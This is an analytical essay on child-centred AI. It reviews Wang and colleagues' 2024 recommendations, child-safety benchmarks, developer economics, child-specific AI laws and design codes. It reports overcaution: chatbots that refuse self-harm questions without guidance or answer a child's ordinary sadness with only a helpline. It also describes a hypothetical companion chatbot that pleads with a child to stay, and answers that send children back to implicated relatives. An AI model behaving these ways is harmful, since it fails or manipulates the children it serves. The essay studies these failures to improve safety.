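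The benchmarks also measure some of what Wang and colleagues found missing. KORA has a category for developmental risk, which includes answers that are too complex for the child's age. KORA's separate category scores can reveal the kind of fault that the school filter's accuracy hid. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* reports that MyDD.ai scores 88.3% overall but 61.9% on developmental risk, which the company's chief executive called "a blind spot".

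Herlin found that the best predictor of a model's overall safety score was how often it suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. The link may be partly circular, since an AI judge grades both. But a test that only looked for the words "trusted adult" could pass an answer that sends a child back to her abuser. Arif and colleagues examined 65 responses to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who was not implicated.

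Krishna-Kumar and colleagues do not measure excessive refusal in CAREBench, because developers' standard benchmarks already penalise it. But those benchmarks are mostly about adults. A chatbot that answered every mention of sadness with a helpline number might do well on CAREBench and still fail a child who wanted to talk about a quarrel with a friend. KIDBench handles this better, because one of its ten categories consists of harmless questions and models lose marks for refusing without offering guidance. When nothing showed that the user was a child, 84% of responses about self-harm refused without offering guidance.

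None of the three benchmarks tests chatbots with real children. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) argues that small studies with people cannot scale to thorough tests across children's stages of development. It would also be wrong to have a distressed ten-year-old confide in a chatbot to test whether it responds badly. KIDBench's simulated child is an imperfect substitute. When three people checked 100 of its questions, they rated 70% as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike.

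Children are also missing from the grading. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues asked parents to rate responses, and a second parent agreed with the first 78% of the time. Arif and colleagues used an AI judge, which they have not calibrated against experts' scores. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), which involved young people in checking AI-based measures of student talk, notes that young people's perspectives are especially rare when such measures are checked. The benchmarks therefore address the complaint about narrow measures better than the complaint about ignoring how children want to be treated.

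Testing the whole product is a further improvement. For KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, testers opened 11 apps as a child would find them, ran 1,144 conversations with a simulated child and checked features such as sign-up, settings and privacy policies. An AI judge rated 47% of the conversations as failures. Ten apps accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without any caution, and eight had no real way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act. The apps' settings looked safer than their conversations, so checking only the settings would have missed the worst problems.

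### What a long-term study would add

KORA acknowledges that short conversations miss attachments that build up over weeks, and that a low score indicates a risk but doesn't prove that any child came to harm. Hajdari (2026) reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT for Teens, models its work on independent crash tests for cars. Engineers can compare crash-test results with injuries in real crashes, but the three chatbot benchmarks have no similar check against what later happens to children.

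Studies with children can be very short. *The Role of Generative AI in Facilitating Social Interactions* (2025) describes a 22-day "longitudinal" test of one system with six autistic children. A test this short can show whether children enjoy a system, but it is hardly long enough to detect a change in their friendships or learning.

A more useful study might follow 600 twelve-year-olds through a school year. Half, chosen at random, would get a homework chatbot that gives complete answers, and the other half one that gives only hints. At the end, the researchers would compare how well the two groups write without AI and ask the children whether they had felt helped or patronised. The study could also test an assumption behind KORA, which penalises a model for giving a direct answer. Oxford CCAI noted this penalty and wondered whether a more nuanced evaluation would be more informative. If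 the children who got complete answers learned just as much, the penalty would look too harsh.

To get evidence faster, Herlin proposes asking AI companies to share anonymised records of how children use their products. These would show what children ask and when they become distressed. But the records would consist of children's private conversations, and researchers could not easily use them to separate a chatbot's effects from the troubles that led a child to it.

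A year-long trial avoids the second problem, but companies may replace the model before the results come out. Newer models are not reliably safer. In KORA's tests, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and the Gemini 3 models scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing a design choice, such as giving hints instead of answers, would therefore make sense, because developers can carry it over from one model to the next.

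## What the paper asks of developers and policymakers

Wang and colleagues end with four recommendations, which they call preliminary. They want designers to involve children and the adults around them, AI ethics organisations to support developers, legislators to write AI rules specific to children, and researchers to work across disciplines. They do not prioritise these recommendations or name an organisation to carry them out.

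### Designing with children

Wang and colleagues say that developers of AI for children should work with parents, teachers, practitioners and, above all, children from diverse backgrounds. They suggest holding focus groups with parents, working with teachers to fit a tool to the curriculum, and asking child psychologists whether it suits a child's age.

Researchers call this participatory design, or co-design. In a typical session, a few children try an existing app, talk about what bothers them, and draw or build something they would like better. The researchers then turn recurring ideas into a prototype for other children to try. This lets children influence what gets built, whereas in ordinary user testing they react to a finished product.

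The four authors had already used the method. In *Treat me as your friend, not a number in your database*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) held ten sessions with 53 children aged 7 to 14 in the UK. The sessions were about datafication, online services' practice of recording what children do, analysing it, and using it to make money or steer behaviour. The children wanted services to treat them more humanely and support their autonomy. The researchers concluded that no single design would suit all the children.

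In 2024 the authors cited only this study for the statement that children, parents and other carers "strongly desire a say" in how AI systems treat them. But the study's participants were children, so it is not evidence of what parents want.

The researchers later built an app, CHAITok, to give children more control over their data. They designed it with 50 children, according to EWADA's *CHAITok* (2024), a notice from the Oxford project that funded the work. They then studied the app in 27 sessions with 109 children aged 10 to 13, according to Oxford Martin School's *CHAITok*. The designers deliberately "nudge, prompt and scaffold" children's critical thinking, which may be good for a ten-year-old, though adults still chose what to nudge children towards.

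One objection is that companies may consult children for show. *How can children exercise their agency?*, published on BOLD, a website about child development research, describes companies that claim to involve children but treat them as young producers and future customers. A company could, for instance, let a class choose the colours of a chatbot's avatar after deciding without them to keep their conversations. The *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary code that the British charity 5Rights Foundation published in March 2025, offers a partial remedy. It says companies should tell participants what they did with the advice, so children would at least find out if nothing changed.

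Consultation can also favour articulate children. The 2023 study averaged about five children per session, and in a group that size a talkative 13-year-old can easily drown out a shy seven-year-old. A child who speaks little English may never join. Drawing and individual tasks help with shyness, but recruitment needs separate effort. *Existing Literature on Child-Centered Design* (Veldhuis, Kenny and colleagues, 2024) includes advice on running such sessions and covers involving marginalised groups as a separate topic.

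In July 2026 UNICEF held a workshop for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that the businesses valued children's views but were unsure whether children should take part in testing, and whether using synthetic data or talking to carers would be safer. 5Rights recommends simulated child users where a test could expose children to harm, but simulated users cannot show what real children want.

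### Developers and the money problem

Wang and colleagues want developers to help write ethical principles and the guidelines for putting them into practice. They ask AI ethics organisations to develop industry standards with developers from the bottom up, and propose incentives for developers to form communities and share knowledge.

The main evidence is the 2021 study by Ekambaranathan and colleagues. In 2019 they sent 11,000 emails to developers of parental controls and of Android apps for families and education. They received 134 survey responses and interviewed 20 developers for 24 to 43 minutes each. Fifteen interviewees felt that designing for children carried moral responsibilities, and 90% of survey respondents thought it unethical to sell children's data.

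Earning a living was harder. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said apps without advertising didn't bring in enough money, and one had made about €40 in a year from a paid version. Some users gave paid apps bad ratings because they expected apps to be free. Copycats cloned paid games and released them free with advertisements. One survey respondent had received offers from about ten tracking companies, each worth $100 to $400 a month, for adding their code to an app. The respondent refused, giving up perhaps $1,000 to $4,000 a month.

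Developers also struggled with libraries, ready-made code from other companies that handles tasks such as payments, notifications and usage statistics. Thirteen interviewees found it hard to tell what these libraries did. One team had tried not to collect any data, then discovered that its library for in-app purchases took personal data from buyers.

The third difficulty was finding suitable guidelines for children's apps. Eleven interviewees struggled to do so, and many used Google's app store rules instead. Ekambaranathan and colleagues criticise those rules for promoting Google's own advertising products and neglecting the principle of collecting as little data as possible.

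They conclude that developers "largely respect children's best interests", which is a little generous. Only about 1% of the emails led to a survey response, and developers who answer questions about children's privacy probably care about it more than most. Of those who responded, 95% reported sharing no data with third parties, yet 59% used Google Analytics, which sends usage data to Google. Some developers considered such tools harmless, so the study is better evidence of what developers believe than of what their apps do.

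Better guidance would help with some of this. Ekambaranathan and colleagues propose that regulators maintain a list of approved libraries, so that developers don't have to investigate each one. The list might show the developer who earned €40 how much income they would lose by making a safer choice, but it wouldn't replace that income. The largest gap in the 2024 paper's recommendation is that it leaves out the problem of income, even though the paper cites the study "Money makes the world go around" on missing guidance and third-party services.

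The 2021 study offers no simple fix for tracking in apps. Charging for apps would make privacy a luxury, and paid apps often contain trackers too. Apple Arcade, an ad-free subscription service, had only about 100 games. A rule that applies to every app in a store looks more promising, because developers who limit tracking would no longer have to compete with those who don't. Apple restricted third-party advertising and analytics in 2019, but the researchers thought Google was unlikely to follow, since advertising brought in 83% of its revenue that year.

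At UNICEF's workshop, participants said product managers were overwhelmed and asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards. They also said that safety testing takes time and money, can delay a launch and may create legal risks. They suggested a label or certificate for companies that test well. This might work if enough parents, schools or app stores used it to choose products.

### What the law covers

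Wang and colleagues argue that laws protecting children online contain little about AI. They cite COPPA (the American children's privacy law) and Britain's Online Safety Bill, which had become an Act five months before the paper came out. They also argue that legislators underestimate the need for AI rules specific to children, and suggest that future laws start from the UN's position on children's digital rights.

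The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does include provisions on children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities and distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans software that infers pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems that decide on admissions or grade pupils count as high-risk, and their makers must consider whether the systems are likely to harm under-18s. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The 2021 draft already included the ban on exploiting age and a version of the duty to consider children, so the paper's complaint was somewhat too strong even when the paper appeared.

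In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required services to protect children from harmful content since July 2025. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Age Appropriate Design Code already applies to chatbots that children are likely to use, but it deals with children's data.

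California has gone further on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Its law SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If companies know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. They must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

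Suppose a 13-year-old spends four hours one evening with a companion chatbot that shows her pleas to stay whenever she tries to leave. In the EU, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited her age, distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. In Britain, the Online Safety Act might not apply at all. In California, the company would have to remind her to take a break if it knew her age, but SB 243 does not specifically forbid such pleas.

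The paper's diagnosis was broadly right in 2024 but now needs qualifying. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes how companion chatbots lost their status as a "low-risk" application within six months. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* points to emerging rules in Australia, the EU, the UK and some American states. But few jurisdictions have measures specific to chatbots, according to UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), and UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* finds no comprehensive child-specific AI regulation anywhere.

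The UN's position is also a less complete foundation than Wang and colleagues imply. General Comment 25 recognises AI as part of the digital environment, but ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) says states need further guidance before they can regulate AI effectively on that basis.

Some critics think legislators are already trying to do too much. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and a ban on chatbots for minors. It prefers parental controls and a "child flag", a signal to services that the user is a child, though it does want policymakers to deal with children's conversations about suicide. The objection to universal age checks has some merit, since adults would also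 have to prove their age, often by handing over more data. However, a child flag protects only children whose parents turn it on.

Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests avoiding part of the dispute by regulating design features instead of content. A rule against chatbots begging users to stay would protect the 13-year-old without restricting what she may talk about. The report also recommends reviewing each law's effects after it passes, which is sensible given how little evidence there is about what works.

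In an August 2026 brief, the UN warned against a "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI rules to include children's rights from the outset, according to MLex's *AI, social media firms should prioritize child safety in product design* (2026). Wang and colleagues had similarly said that people sometimes use the speed of technology as an excuse for not having up-to-date laws.

They also say their recommendation would bring professional accountability, but they hardly develop the idea. A medical regulator can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, whereas software developers generally need no licence. Lawsuits may fill some of the gap. American juries have recently found major platforms liable for designing features to maximise engagement at the expense of children's well-being, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap*. Those cases concerned platforms in general.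 Liability also has a drawback, because participants in UNICEF's workshop said that fear of lawsuits and regulators discourages companies from disclosing how their products affect children. A law requiring every company to report the same facts would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing them first.

### Working across disciplines

Wang and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a "transformative discipline" centred on children. They observe that design researchers study how children experience AI, education researchers study what children learn from it, and policy researchers study its effects on society. The new discipline would bring these groups together with lawyers and algorithm specialists. But it could become another separate field, since it would soon have its own journals and vocabulary. For most products, a team drawn from the existing fields would probably be enough.

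Wang and Zhao helped run workshops on child-centred AI at the CHI conference in 2023 and 2024, with 67 participants from 13 countries and regions. Participants proposed principles, picked good and bad examples of AI for children, and redesigned existing applications. They thought current guidelines neglected play, care and children with special needs, and that experts in child development, learning and ethics still worked separately. They also reported that developers see little reward for careful ethical design because consumers seldom recognise its value, which is a reason to doubt that a safety label would be enough.

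In 2025 the organisers concluded that policies and regulations were still not written in terms that designers and developers use. Zhao's lab repeats the criticism in Oxford CCAI's *Commentary published at IEEE*, arguing that the EU AI Act and the Online Safety Act show commitment to protecting children, but that policies often lack practical guidance for the people who build AI systems. The lab thinks researchers in human-computer interaction could supply this guidance.

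They probably could supply some of it, but the workshops are weak evidence that they are the missing experts. The organisers recruited through their own website, social media, word of mouth and mailing lists in that field. Lawyers or teachers might have identified a different gap. The workshops also produced a framework in which children first learn to use AI, then engage with it, control it and finally question its decisions. Agency comes last there, whereas Zhao's 2026 article treats it as the basis of every other principle.

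A special issue of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* continued the effort with papers on AI literacy, creative learning, design methods, social and emotional development, and privacy, as listed in Oxford CCAI's *Special issue editorial published at IJHCS*. The editorial's themes include a shift from passive protection to supported autonomy. The editorial calls for clearer concepts of agency and for designers to pursue agency and ethics together. The collection brings education and design closer together, but law is not among its topics.

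Participants in UNICEF's workshop described a similar problem within companies, where engineers, lawyers, product managers and human rights staff all make decisions about AI but are disconnected from one another. As with the arithmetic program, a shared vocabulary would not settle who makes these decisions.

### From a principle to a complaint button

The 5Rights code comes closest to the practical guidance that Wang and colleagues wanted. It divides the life of an AI system into nine stages, from preparation to retirement, and sets out what a company should have done by the end of each. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* is broader, with ten requirements for governments and businesses. Its third version, released in December 2025, adds material on AI companions, child labour in the AI supply chain and AI-generated sexual abuse material.

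| The 2024 paper's request | 5Rights code | UNICEF guidance, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Involve children and other stakeholders | Consult children and experts, and report back to them | Ensure inclusion of and for children; the guidance itself drew on a study in 12 countries |
| Support developers | A staged process, a checklist and short case studies | A checklist, with tools and company case studies from version 2 |
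| Establish accountability | A senior person in charge, written records and executives' approval | Regulation, oversight and compliance |
| Combine disciplines | A team with technical, legal, child development and children's rights expertise | Advice from experts in several sectors, but no model team in the ten requirements |

Developers can build specific safeguards more easily than they can build "accountability" as an abstract principle. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot to children aged 8 to 16. The 5Rights code requires that children can easily report a problem and seek a remedy. According to the code, a 16-year-old may be able to complain alone, but it would be unreasonable to expect this of an eight-year-old. So the team could put a report button in the chat and add a form that a parent or teacher can open without logging in. The team would prioritise complaints about children,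 explain its decisions in words a child can understand and provide a human contact for emergencies. It would then record its reasoning, and executives would sign it off.

Zhao co-wrote the 2024 paper and is also listed as a contributor to the code. But 5Rights names a different work as the starting point, a 2023 Alan Turing Institute review that called for practical measures. The similarities between the paper and the code are not evidence that the paper influenced it.

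5Rights says that a lack of resources is no excuse, and that a company that cannot meet the code should keep its system away from children or not build it. Small companies may bring in outside experts and let one person fill several roles. This standard is defensible for a product that could seriously hurt a child. But because the code is voluntary, a careful two-person studio would pay for the extra work while a competitor that copied its product ignored the code. 5Rights hopes that regulators will use the code as a benchmark, which would help the studio.
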